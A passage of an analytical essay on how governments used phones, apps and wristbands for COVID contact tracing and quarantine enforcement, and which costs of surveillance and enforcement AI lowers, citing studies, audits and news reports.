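The length of the infection chains matters even more. Six per cent of 1.7 million is about 102,000 infected people, and 61 per cent of that is about 62,000. For the total to reach 284,000, each of those 62,000 people must have prevented four to five cases on average. Most of the averted cases would therefore have occurred further down the chain, where nobody could observe them.

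For the other estimate, Wymant and colleagues matched neighbouring local authorities that had similar case rates before the launch, and adjusted for wealth, poverty and how rural they were. Each extra percentage point of app use was associated with 2.3 per cent fewer cases. If the app has no effect below 15 per cent uptake, this implies that it averted 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. There were 1.9 million actual cases in the period, so the first estimate implies that the app prevented 13 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have occurred, and the second implies 24 per cent.

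People who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, which would make the app look more effective than it was. An area's app use was correlated with its case numbers from before the app existed. Matching removed that correlation, but Wymant and colleagues accept that any remaining difference in how careful people were would make the estimate of 594,000 too high. They also suggest that the model's estimate may be too low, because some users kept their distance from others to avoid an alert.

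An upgrade to the app at the end of October 2020 provides a useful test. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, report that the upgrade led to 2.9 times as many alerts per case and that the app's estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The growth in the model's estimate is weak evidence, because the model multiplies by the number of alerts. The comparison of neighbouring areas does not use alerts, and its estimate of the reduction in cases per percentage point of uptake rose from 1.1 to 2.7 per cent. Careful people were presumably just as careful before the upgrade, so their habits cannot easily explain the change.

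However, the margins of error on those two figures overlap, and a national lockdown and a more infectious variant arrived in the same weeks. In one secondary analysis, areas with more users had slightly *more* cases before the upgrade. Several of the researchers had worked on the app or advised the health department, which ran the app and paid for part of the research. The app very probably prevented a substantial number of infections in late 2020, but it is unclear from the evidence whether the number was closer to 100,000 or 600,000.

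Kendall and colleagues extended the model to the app's first full year and estimated that the app averted about a million cases (with a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths. These estimates depend on a guess that an alert led people to cut their risky contacts by 60 per cent until May 2021 and by 40 per cent after that. They could not repeat the comparison of neighbouring areas, because people were travelling more and immunity varied from place to place.

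The estimate also assumes that other policies would have been the same without the app. If higher case numbers had led ministers to impose a lockdown sooner, the app would have prevented fewer infections than estimated, but it would also have prevented days of lockdown that the estimate doesn't count.

People could stop using the app whenever it became a nuisance. In June and July 2021 it sent so many alerts that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". The number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. An earlier rule requiring venues to record their visitors had increased use, since many people installed the app to check in.

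### Seventeen extra contacts in Australia

Florian Vogt and colleagues evaluated the COVIDSafe app in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, by following 619 cases between May and November 2020. The app was running on the phones of 137 of these people (22 per cent) and recorded 205 contacts. Health staff judged that only 79 of those were close contacts, and interviews had already identified 62 of them. Only the app found the other 17, out of more than 25,000 close contacts in the state, and none of the 17 turned out to be infected.

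Low uptake only partly explains why the app missed so many contacts. If 22 per cent of contacts also had the app, it could have covered about 5 per cent of meetings, but it picked up 0.3 per cent of close contacts. The software often failed to register other phones unless it was open on the screen, especially on iPhones. It also flagged people in neighbouring flats and in separate cars at drive-through testing sites as contacts.

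Poletto and Boëlle (2022), in *Learning from the initial deployment of digital contact tracing apps*, explain why the results look so different from Britain's. New South Wales had few cases, and its human tracers found more than 40 close contacts per case, compared with fewer than two in the British study. COVIDSafe therefore had to improve on human tracing that was already excellent and had time to spare. Australian staff also checked each contact before acting on it, which probably removed the app's main advantage, speed. Without those checks, though, more than half of the people the app flagged would have been quarantined unnecessarily for two weeks.

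Phones can detect contacts much better than COVIDSafe did. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, analysed millions of contacts recorded by Norway's first app, which 12.5 per cent of adults used. They put the app's technical efficacy at 80 per cent and estimated that manual tracing would have missed at least 11 per cent of the contacts the app found.

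### The Shin Bet against human tracers

Israel's system had the coverage that the apps lacked. *Spy Agency's Phone Surveillance Detected a Third of Israel's Covid-19 Cases* (Kabir, 2020) describes a Health Ministry report that credited the Shin Bet with identifying 4,089 cases by 10 May. Israel's state comptroller, who audits the government, found that phone tracing had located about three times as many exposed people as human tracers had, according to Israel Hayom (2020).

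Phone tracing was much less accurate than interviews, however. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that the agency had located 499,577 contacts by early August 2020, of whom 17,719 tested positive. The table compares the accuracy of the two methods and shows how many other people went into quarantine for each infected person found.

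| Method | Contacts who tested positive | Others quarantined per positive |
|---|---|---|
| Shin Bet, during the audit | 3.5% | 28 |
| Shin Bet, its own later figure | 4.6% | 21 |
| Shin Bet, as adjusted by the Health Ministry | 7.3% | 13 |
| Interviews with patients | about 24% | 3 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Shin Bet because patients always name the people they live with, who are the most likely to be infected and the easiest to find without surveillance. After the ministry adjusted for relatives and duplicates, the gap was still more than threefold.

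Most of the uninfected people in the table may have been quarantined correctly, because anyone who had spent 15 minutes beside a patient was right to stay at home, even if they turned out to be healthy. The people quarantined by mistake were those who had never been near a patient, and nobody knows how many there were. Israel Hayom cites 62 per cent of appeals to the Health Ministry as evidence of false positives, but people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among everyone in quarantine was probably lower. Those quarantined by mistake were forced to stay at home for up to two weeks because of a location error.

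Human contact tracing, the alternative to phone tracking, was poor at first. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel had one tracer per 9,000 residents, against one per 2,200 in England. Of 76 investigations sampled by Israel's State Comptroller, 64 per cent began four days after the positive test. The government then hired and reassigned staff until it had about 3,000 interviewers in November 2020. The comptroller's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) found that they began most investigations within 5 to 12 hours and completed at least 95 per cent, as long as new cases stayed below 3,000 a day. At the peak in January 2021, the share completed fell to 89 per cent.

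Interviewers also depended on patients' cooperation, which the state hardly tried to enforce. About 4,500 patients refused to take part, and the Health Ministry referred one of them to the police. Phone records don't depend on interviewers' capacity or patients' cooperation, so they are most useful when cases are rising too fast for interviewers to keep up or when patients won't talk.

It is still unclear how many cases only the Shin Bet could have found. By late January 2021, 48 per cent of confirmed patients had already been on a list of contacts, but that figure combines phone tracing with interviews. In 2021 the comptroller was still recommending that the ministry and the agency work out what each method contributed.

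Israel also had a voluntary app, HaMagen, but only about 900,000 people were using it in August 2020. In one week that summer, 71,600 people downloaded it and 74,000 removed it.

### Faster tracing in South Korea and Singapore

Speed matters because infected people soon pass the virus on. Wymant and colleagues assumed an average of 5.5 days between catching the virus and infecting someone else. If tracers take a week to reconstruct a patient's movements, many contacts will have infected others before a tracer calls them.

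South Korea reduced that delay considerably. *Confirmed Case Card Payment Information Automatically Sent to Epidemiological Investigation System* (Seo) quotes a health official who said in February 2021 that the analysis had taken about a week before the new software and two days with it. The system's better-known figure of ten minutes covers only the analysis once the data have arrived. A year after the launch, ten minutes for the whole process was still a forecast, because card companies' records were not yet sent automatically.

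Gong and colleagues surveyed 190 South Korean contact tracers, about a tenth of the total. Of those surveyed, 86 per cent found card records useful, while 21 per cent found handwritten visitor logs useful. After an outbreak in Seoul's Itaewon nightclubs, officials could reach only 41 per cent of the people listed in one club's handwritten log.

*COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* reports that by July 2021 South Korea had failed to establish the route of infection for 21.4 per cent of its cases, compared with 60.9 per cent in Japan, which did not use such records. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the software. The figures also measure how often officials could establish how someone was infected, not how many infections the tracing prevented.

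Singapore's government said its digital tools cut the time needed to find and quarantine close contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. Those tools included a compulsory check-in system for venues, so TraceTogether's own contribution is unknown. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* describes an early test in which 18 hospital doctors carried the app for ten days in May 2020. The app detected none of the contacts that medical records showed, while wearable tags detected 97 per cent.

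### More attempted than achieved

Phone tracing shows that technology can expand what governments do, at least in the weak sense that they attempt new policies. Once smartphones were common, dozens of governments attempted a policy that none had tried in earlier epidemics, and many of them launched it within a few months.

The effect of contact-tracing apps varied widely. In New South Wales, no one could identify any infections that COVIDSafe had prevented. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app averted at most 10,894 infections between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most. The NHS app may have averted several hundred thousand infections in about three months.

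Forecasts were a poor guide to these results. Modellers had projected that COVIDSafe would reduce cases by a quarter if 27 per cent of Australians downloaded it. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* reviewed 37 studies from 2020 and 2021 and reported that digital tracing cut infections and deaths by more than 60 per cent. But 24 of those were modelling studies, in which researchers have to assume how many people will install an app and follow its instructions.

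Governments could launch an app, but its effect depended on test results arriving quickly, enough people installing it and contacts staying at home. Where the state identified contacts by name, it could at least order them to quarantine. It then had to check whether they obeyed, and half a million contacts, as in Israel, are far too many to visit every day.

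## How did states enforce quarantine at a distance?

A quarantine order requires a named person to stay at a known address for a fixed time, which in 2020 was usually 14 days. It is easier to police than a general lockdown because the authorities already know whom to check and where, but checking often enough is difficult. Several governments used phones and wristbands for some of the checks, and their systems differed most in what happened after a device raised an alert.

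### Taiwan's electronic fence

In January 2020 Taiwan began ordering travellers from China to quarantine at home, but at first it struggled to keep a list of them. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how airport staff had to pick these travellers out of 70,000 arrivals a day and take their details on paper. The details passed through the health department, the home ministry and local government before reaching the village chief who was supposed to check on them. Some of the phone numbers and addresses were wrong. In mid-February Taiwan replaced the paper with an online form that travellers filled in before departure.

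The form also supplied the phone number that Taiwan's "electronic fence" needed. The five main phone companies estimated each phone's position from nearby masts. If a phone left the area or went dead, the system texted its owner and alerted local officials and the police. Jyan Hong-wei, the official leading the work, told the Taipei Times (2020) that the authorities would call or visit within 15 minutes. Officials had considered an app, but they feared that approval would take too long.

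Milo Hsieh, a student interviewed by Quartz, woke to find two police officers at his door after his phone battery died and the phone was off for about 15 minutes. The fence was then monitoring some 55,000 people, and Jyan said that only about 1 per cent of alerts were false alarms, mostly because of poor reception in rural areas or tall buildings. That figure seems to cover only location errors, and not cases like Hsieh's, where the alert was correct because the phone was off but the police visit was still wasted.

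The fence also missed breaches. *Mobile Health Apps That Help With COVID-19 Management* puts its accuracy at 300 metres, so it could easily miss a walk to the corner shop. People could also leave their phones behind. Mike Lee, the chairman of a publishing company, did so while exercising and attending business meetings, and was fined NT$500,000 (about US$17,000), according to the Taipei Times (2020).

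Officials phoned people in quarantine up to twice a day, partly to catch this. Police on patrol could also look people up in a database of quarantine orders, and they caught more than a dozen offenders in places such as bars and karaoke parlours.

### Wristbands in Hong Kong and South Korea

A wristband makes it harder to leave the phone at home and go out. *OGCIO's Home Quarantine System* (Wong, 2020) reports that Hong Kong's government asked a local research centre for a solution on 28 January 2020, and that health officials fitted the first band a week later. The band kept a Bluetooth link to a phone that had to stay plugged in at home. Damaging the band, losing the signal or unplugging the phone set off an alert.

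A later, disposable band worked with an app called StayHomeSafe, which monitored the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other signals detectable in the home for changes that suggested the wearer had left. The government said the system did not track people's location.

Only about 2,000 of some 6,000 bands could be activated in the first mass rollout, Leung reported in the South China Morning Post, and the authorities needed hours to fix the problem. The police also used tips from the public, which led them to seven suspected quarantine breakers on 23 March 2020, according to the Hong Kong Government.

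In 2022 Hong Kong also used wristbands for Covid patients isolating at home. It stopped during that spring's wave because there were too many infections, Choy and Heung reported in *Coronavirus* on a day with more than 29,000 new cases. The scheme resumed in July. When an alert came in, staff phoned the patient and passed suspicious cases to the health department. By late August there had been about 140 such cases, and The Standard reported that some of the patients had gone to see a doctor, which the rules allowed.

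South Korea used tracking bands more sparingly. It monitored most people through a phone app or twice-daily calls, along with some random visits, and local governments lent phones to people who had none. When some people began leaving their phones at home, the government introduced bands for those it caught breaking the rules.

### Selfies on demand

Poland, South Australia and Moscow made people use their phones to prove they were at home. Poland launched its Home Quarantine app in March 2020 and soon made it compulsory for most people in quarantine. The app prompted users at unpredictable times to send a selfie within 20 minutes. Software compared the face with a stored photo and checked the phone's location. A missed or failed check alerted the police, who also kept visiting people in person.

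South Australia tried much the same idea in 2021 with about 50 residents returning from other states. They had 15 minutes to respond to each request from an app, according to iTnews' *SA govt trials home quarantine app with facial recognition, GPS tracking*. Triple M's *SA Home Quarantine App Trial To Include 'Selected' Travellers* reports that the app made three requests a day and participants also faced three random in-person checks. The trial therefore could not show whether the app would have worked without those checks.

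Moscow's Social Monitoring app, introduced in April 2020, used GPS to track Covid patients and people with similar symptoms, and required them to send selfies. Anyone who missed a request was automatically fined 4,000 roubles, about US$56 (Human Rights Watch, 2020). They could explain only after being fined, whereas in Taiwan an alert led to a text, a call or a visit, which gave people a chance to explain first.

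### Moscow's wrongful fines

In just over a month, Moscow issued about 54,000 fines to users of a quarantine app that had nearly 70,000 registered users, according to Euronews (2020). Thirty per cent of the people fined received more than one. Some requests for a picture arrived in the middle of the night, and patients woke to find that they had already been fined. Others tried to respond, but the app froze or failed to send the picture.

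In *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain*, Marina Khublarova told Luxmoore that the app prompted her to take a selfie every two hours, day and night. She kept taking them in a hospital ward, but the city still fined her twice for 30 April, the day an ambulance took her away. Svetlana Bystrova never installed the app and accepted that she might owe a fine for that, but she was also fined twice because the app had supposedly detected her outside her flat.

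It is unclear how many of the fines were wrong. Human Rights Watch put the number at hundreds, if not thousands, while the head of the city's technology department said none had been issued by mistake. By the end of May, people had filed more than 2,500 complaints and over 200 appeals. The city cancelled 468 fines, less than 1 per cent of the total, because the app had asked for selfies at night. It also cancelled two fines against Irina Karabulatova, a professor who had been bedridden for a year, and apologised to her after her case made national news.

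The city refused a general amnesty and told people to appeal. But a legal aid worker helping more than 100 of them told Euronews that the city relied on the app's data alone, while the people it had fined had to prove their innocence. This was hard to do when the only official record showed that they had not stayed at home.

The app penalised people for failing to answer their phones, so a patient who was asleep at home could be fined without breaking quarantine. Polinsky and Shavell showed that fining people who obey a rule weakens deterrence. Human Rights Watch also warned that the app could discourage people from seeking tests or treatment. If so, the city would detect fewer infections and quarantine fewer infected people.

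### China's health codes

China used health codes to control where people could go. The first appeared in Hangzhou in February 2020, and other cities and provinces soon built their own, mostly inside the payment and messaging apps Alipay and WeChat. Users entered their identity details and answered questions about their health and travel. The software combined the answers with official records and gave each person a coloured QR code.

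*Analyzing the Essential Attributes of Nationally Issued COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* reports that a green code allowed free movement, a yellow code meant seven days of home quarantine, and a red code meant 14 days of quarantine for a confirmed patient. The researchers could not establish how the system assigned or removed a colour, and users often could not tell why their code had changed or how to correct it. The rules varied by place, and later in the pandemic many cities required a recent negative test to keep a code green.

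Guards and staff checked the codes at stations, shops, offices and the gates of housing compounds. A person with a red code could still walk out of an unguarded front door, but could do little once outside. In terms of Becker's model, the codes both reduced the gain from breaking quarantine and raised the chance of being caught. They also moved much of the enforcement work to businesses and neighbourhood committees, which had to put someone at each entrance.

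The same check can exclude people for any reason officials choose, and in 2022 officials in Henan used red codes to stop bank depositors from protesting. China dropped most of the checks that December. In August 2022, Hong Kong introduced a red code for patients, alongside its wristbands, and an amber code that kept recent arrivals out of places where people took off their masks.

### How much labour did the devices save?

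Hong Kong had 66,141 people in home quarantine on 29 March 2020, according to a presentation by its technology office (OGCIO, 2020). If an officer can make 20 home visits in a shift, visiting each person once a day would take about 3,300 officers. Hong Kong ran its monitoring with just over 700 staff and civil service volunteers, who also fitted wristbands, staffed a helpdesk and investigated possible breaches. That number excludes the police who followed up suspected offenders, but this rough comparison still suggests that monitoring with wristbands took far fewer staff than daily visits would have, and the wristbands checked people much more often.

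How much staff time states saved depended largely on the kind of technology they used. Before it had enough wristbands, Hong Kong asked people in quarantine to share their location over WhatsApp or WeChat. More than 80,000 people did this, and the technology office called the method labour-intensive because staff had to contact each of them daily. Staff also made over 180,000 spot-check calls by the end of April, slightly more than one for each person who had been in quarantine.

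Taiwan's electronic fence saved less labour than its reputation suggests. At three minutes a call, phoning 55,000 people twice a day takes 5,500 hours of work daily, or nearly 700 eight-hour shifts. Lo and colleagues report that the caseload put great pressure on local officials, and the government added a chatbot to the messaging app LINE to take over some of the daily health checks.

Local officials also looked after people in quarantine. *Reopening safely* (Lin, Mullen and colleagues, 2020) describes how officials visited new arrivals to set up the tracking on their phones and bring a care package. Other staff and volunteers arranged meals and childcare, and the local environmental department collected rubbish twice a week. Without this help, people would have had good reasons to go out.

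States also needed people to judge excuses for leaving quarantine. Taiwan fined a man for leaving, then revoked the fine after learning that debt collectors had mistaken him for a friend of his and kidnapped him, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Even accurate location data could have led to the wrong decision.

### Why did people stay at home?

Recorded breaches were rare in Taiwan and South Korea. *Self-Quarantine Noncompliance During the COVID-19 Pandemic in South Korea* (Ryu, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) reports a median of 1.6 breaches a day per 10,000 people in quarantine. Multiplying this rate by 14 makes it comparable with Taiwan's figure, which covers a whole quarantine.

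| Place and period | People covered | Recorded breaches or fines | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, to early September 2020 | More than 270,000 in total | 899 people fined | About 0.33% per quarantine |
| South Korea, March to June 2020 | About 36,600 on a typical day | 6 breaches on a typical day | About 0.22% per quarantine |
| Moscow, April and May 2020 | Nearly 70,000 app users | About 54,000 fines | About 77 fines per 100 users |

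Moscow's reported rate of quarantine breaches was 200 times Taiwan's, but most of the gap probably reflects what each system counted as a breach and whether anyone checked before issuing a fine, rather than how often people broke quarantine. The low figures also need caution because they include only breaches that the authorities discovered. Taiwan's reported rate would be just as low if many people had gone out without their phones and escaped notice.

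Monitoring was also only one of several reasons to obey. Taiwan paid people without sick leave NT$1,000 for each day in quarantine (about US$33), and anyone who broke the rules lost the money. Fines started at about US$3,300, so losing at most another US$500 cannot have added much deterrence. The payment probably helped more by letting people afford to stay at home. South Korea also compensated people in quarantine, and employers for lost wages.

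Higher fines seem to have done little to reduce breaches. South Korea raised its maximum fine from 3 million to 10 million won (about US$8,300) on 5 April 2020, and Ryu and colleagues found no significant change in breaches. This fits research showing that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, but the support is weak. The study covers only two weeks before the increase, and with about six breaches a day, the number had little room to fall. South Korea had also extended quarantine to all overseas arrivals on 1 April, so the people in quarantine before and after the fine increase were different.

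The effect of trust on compliance is harder to isolate. In a February 2020 poll, people in Taiwan gave their government 84 points out of 100 for its handling of the epidemic. Eigen and Wang (2020), in *Country Spotlight*, think this helps explain why people complied, but add that some may have accepted the fence because they did not understand how it worked. Hsieh did not know that a dead battery would bring the police, so the prospect of a police visit for that reason could not have influenced him beforehand.

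Closing the border made Taiwan's quarantine scheme manageable, because the electronic fence never had to handle normal levels of travel. Taiwan barred most foreign visitors on 19 March 2020, the same day it extended quarantine to all arrivals. According to Lo and colleagues, about 7,000 people a day entered after that. At the earlier rate of 70,000 a day, a 14-day quarantine for everyone would have confined nearly a million people at once.

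Quarantine itself clearly caught infections. Of Taiwan's 356 imported cases up to the end of June 2020, 150 tested positive during their 14 days at home. Those people might otherwise have been out in public, but the figures do not show how many would have stayed at home without the phone tracking. (Jyan, who led work on the fence, is one of the paper's authors.)

### Quarantine without tracking

Many governments ordered travellers to quarantine at home without any electronic monitoring. Taiwan had done so during the 2003 SARS epidemic, when it quarantined more than 130,000 people. Britain introduced home quarantine for most arrivals in June 2020 and relied largely on phone calls and spot checks. Governments could therefore attempt the policy without electronic monitoring, but Chen Chi-mai, then Taiwan's vice premier, told Quartz that traditional methods could not have monitored everyone coming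 back from China.

Home quarantine could fail without follow-up. *Shortfalls in home quarantine for COVID-19 prevention* describes a traveller in Botswana who received only spoken instructions at the airport and then mixed with many people, leading to the country's first eight local infections. But the paper also attributes the breach to poor transport arrangements and the lack of any active follow-up, which a daily phone call might have provided.

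From April 2020, New Zealand sent almost everyone who arrived to government-controlled hotels instead of letting them go home, so it did not have to enforce quarantine at a distance. Guards stood at the doors, and guests were tested regularly. More than 200,000 people passed through these hotels in two years. New Zealand recorded 25 Covid deaths in 2020 and Taiwan recorded seven, so two island states with strict borders got similar results with very different methods of enforcement.

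Hotel quarantine, however, could not expand as quickly as quarantine enforced by an app. New Zealand had a few thousand rooms, while Hong Kong had 66,000 people in home quarantine at one time. New Zealand therefore had to ration places, and many citizens abroad could not get home. In 2022 its High Court ruled that the way the government allocated rooms had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to return. Australia also capped arrivals, and South Australia's trial was partly meant to reduce demand for hotel quarantine.

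Electronic monitoring thus let governments quarantine far more people at once without building or renting somewhere to put them. But a wristband cannot stop someone who stays home from infecting the family they live with. Hong Kong and Taiwan both had working systems for checking that people stayed at home, but decided that home was no longer safe enough. Hong Kong moved most overseas arrivals into hotels in December 2020, and Taiwan ended home quarantine for arrivals in mid-2021 as the more infectious Delta variant spread.

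## Which costs of enforcement does AI lower?

So far, AI has mainly lowered the cost of detecting violations and identifying people. It has done less to lower the cost of deciding cases and imposing penalties. A technology can make one step of enforcement almost free while the others stay expensive. For example, phones and wristbands made it cheap to check whether people in quarantine had left home, but officials still had to visit them and judge their excuses.

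### Following a car for 28 days

Electronic tracking made information cheap to collect long before AI could interpret it. Bankston and Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014) estimates what US federal agents would spend to follow a car secretly. Following it by eye takes five agents in separate cars, at an hourly cost of $50 per agent and $5 per car. A GPS tracker wired to the car's battery takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, plus a $40 monthly subscription.

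| Method | Agents on duty throughout | Cost per hour over 28 days | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 5 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | 2 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | 0 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest network | 0 | $0.04 | $30 |

Almost all the saving comes from not having agents on duty. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use in early 2012. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following about 3,000 cars by eye would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the FBI employed, even if every agent worked around the clock. If agents worked the FBI's average week of 50 hours, it would take about 50,000.

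Bankston and Soltani wrote the essay in response to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Five of the nine justices thought that tracking someone for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they did not say how long was too long. Bankston and Soltani proposed a test based on cost. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it violates that expectation, and the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, should apply. The law would then limit surveillance that high costs used to limit. They admit that the tenfold line is "somewhat arbitrary".

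The Supreme Court has since extended protection to phone location histories, holding in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain them from Google. The court cited both how revealing and personal these records are and the fact that they let police reconstruct people's movements "with no real effort". Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that the decision does not ban police from using location histories.

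### Reading what the state already holds

Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of collecting locations, not the cost of reviewing them. The omission matters little for a single suspect, but agencies that collect records on millions of people often cannot read them. For example, US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that FinCEN receives roughly 4 million of these reports a year and reads almost none. Immigration agents search the database of these reports about a million times a year, so a report can still matter once somebody has a reason to look for it.

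Older software could find a name or flag every payment above a threshold, but a person had to read a bank clerk's account of a strange loan and judge whether the explanation made sense. Large language models can do much of this work. They can summarise documents, translate them and compare their contents, and many can also describe images.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) puts the bill at $30 billion a year. *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026), a set of notes on Patel's argument, gives the assumptions:

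- 100 million cameras
- one frame from each camera every 10 seconds
- 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which AI companies price text and images)
- $0.10 per million tokens

The arithmetic is right, and the number of cameras is plausible. A court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got* put the figure at about 70 million in 2018. But the estimate covers only the AI processing. Many cameras belong to shops and households, so a government would also have to obtain and transmit the footage. Sampling one frame every 10 seconds could also easily miss a three-second theft.

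Much less is known about what governments do with these tools, especially in intelligence. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 and focused on Britain, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to interpret very large amounts of public and private data. It says the tools can probably map relationships, analyse sentiment, track and predict movements, and pick out targets. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, had to infer most of this from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements.

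In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote that their services used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find important information in a "sea of data". Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has confirmed using digital tools to analyse the social media posts of visa and green card applicants. These statements show that agencies have adopted the technology, but not how well it works or how many more people they can now monitor.

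### Putting a name to a breach

Face recognition can often supply the names missing from a model's description of a street scene, if the government has photographs of the people in it. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best software failed in 0.2 per cent of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, down from 4 per cent in 2014. A person looking at one photo a second would need about four working years to go through that database once.

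Those were mostly good, front-facing portraits, and street cameras take worse pictures. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London police's live system in 2023. At one common setting, it recognised 89 per cent of the people on a watchlist who walked past the camera. With 10,000 faces on the list, it also wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. Software has probably improved since both tests, but a busy station can have hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so even with a low error rate, police would stop dozens of innocent people.

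AI can also identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify the person behind an online profile. They removed the identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their real identities, then gave the agent what was left. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90 per cent of its answers were right. It declined to answer in most of the other 87 cases.

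Each attempt by the agent cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours. Three hours at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour would cost $150, at least 25 times what the agent cost per correct identification.

Lermen and colleagues stress that these profiles were much easier to identify than most, because people who link their real names to an account are not trying to hide. A more realistic test used interviews, partly redacted by their publisher, in which scientists discussed their work. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

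Lermen and colleagues think language models make this kind of identification cheaper rather than giving investigators a new ability, since a skilled person would notice the same clues. Governments have long been able to identify a particular anonymous dissident if they cared enough. At a few dollars per person, they could try to identify everyone who criticised a minister anonymously, although at 90 per cent precision one in ten identifications would be wrong.

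### When budgets stop binding

The price of this work is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a difficult science exam cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

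Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found prices fell about 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also find that the price of a capability falls more slowly as it ages, at a rate of about 4.7-fold a year once it is two years old. The table applies three of these rates to the $30 billion camera estimate.

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
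|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | $9.4 billion | $2.9 billion | $920 million |
| 4.7-fold | $6.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $290 million |
| 13-fold | $2.3 billion | $180 million | $14 million |

The middle row is probably the best guide, because AI models have been able to describe photographs for several years. But none of these rates comes from tests on camera footage, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The choice of rate changes only how soon the cost falls, and a rich country could afford any of the figures in the last column.

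Steady price falls are also a problem for Bankston and Soltani's test. They compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, so a GPS tracker counts as new because it costs far less than a beeper. If prices fall 13-fold over a year and a new model comes out each quarter, each model costs slightly more than half as much as the last. No model is then ten times cheaper than the one before, and the test might never apply, even once prices are thousands of times lower than at the start. A court could avoid this by comparing every technique with costs in one fixed year, but it would then have to decide which year's level of privacy to preserve.

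AI can lower the cost of reading documents so far that an agency's budget no longer limits how many it reads. If a FinCEN analyst costs $50 an hour and needs 15 minutes per report, reading all 4 million reports would cost $50 million a year. A model that processes 4,000 tokens per report at $1 per million tokens could read them all for $16,000. Any further fall in price would make almost no difference, because the agency could already afford to read every report.

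But somebody then has to act on what the model finds. If 1 per cent of the reports each need 40 hours of an investigator's time, the resulting 40,000 investigations would cost $80 million. For an agency that already read everything, AI would reduce the total cost from $130 million to about $80 million, a saving of less than 40 per cent. An agency that used to read almost nothing would face $80 million of new work. The tax department that Bullock and colleagues describe had this problem, and its follow-up was slow.

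Smaller agencies can benefit from cheap AI too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models. At that pace, a town council could soon use an office computer to run models as capable as those that only the largest AI companies could offer a year earlier.

### What remains expensive

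Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) predicts systems that work like speed cameras for any rule a government chooses, telling people about their violations and fining them immediately. Sending the fine already costs little. As with Moscow's quarantine app, the work is in handling the complaints that follow.

If automated checks produce a hundred times as many fines and people contest the same share of them, officials will have a hundred times as many disputes to settle. AI can help officials by summarising case files, translating testimony and drafting decisions. It can also help people contest their fines. McKenzie says AI is unusually good at writing the kind of letter that gets a US bank to correct a mistake, and it could presumably write an appeal against a fine just as well. An appeal that once took an evening to write might take a minute, so more people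 would appeal.

Where the law guarantees a hearing before a judge, the number of judges and courtrooms limits how many cases the state can decide. In late 2025 the Crown Court in England and Wales, which tries serious crimes, had nearly 80,000 cases waiting. Better detection would make that queue longer. A government could avoid hearings by replacing prosecutions with automatic penalties, but it would have to change the law to do so, however cheap AI becomes.

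Detention also depends on buildings and guards. A prison place in England and Wales costs more than £50,000 a year. Electronic monitoring can replace some detention, as it did for home quarantine in Hong Kong, but only while most people cooperate. If someone cuts off their wristband and leaves, the authorities have to find them and bring them back.

Making people comply when they refuse takes physical force, or the threat of it. Taiwan's electronic fence depended on police officers who could go to someone's door. AI can help officers decide where to go and which alerts to ignore, which makes better use of their time. It does much less to help them arrest someone who resists. A government facing thousands of people who refuse to pay fines still needs enough officers willing to confront them.

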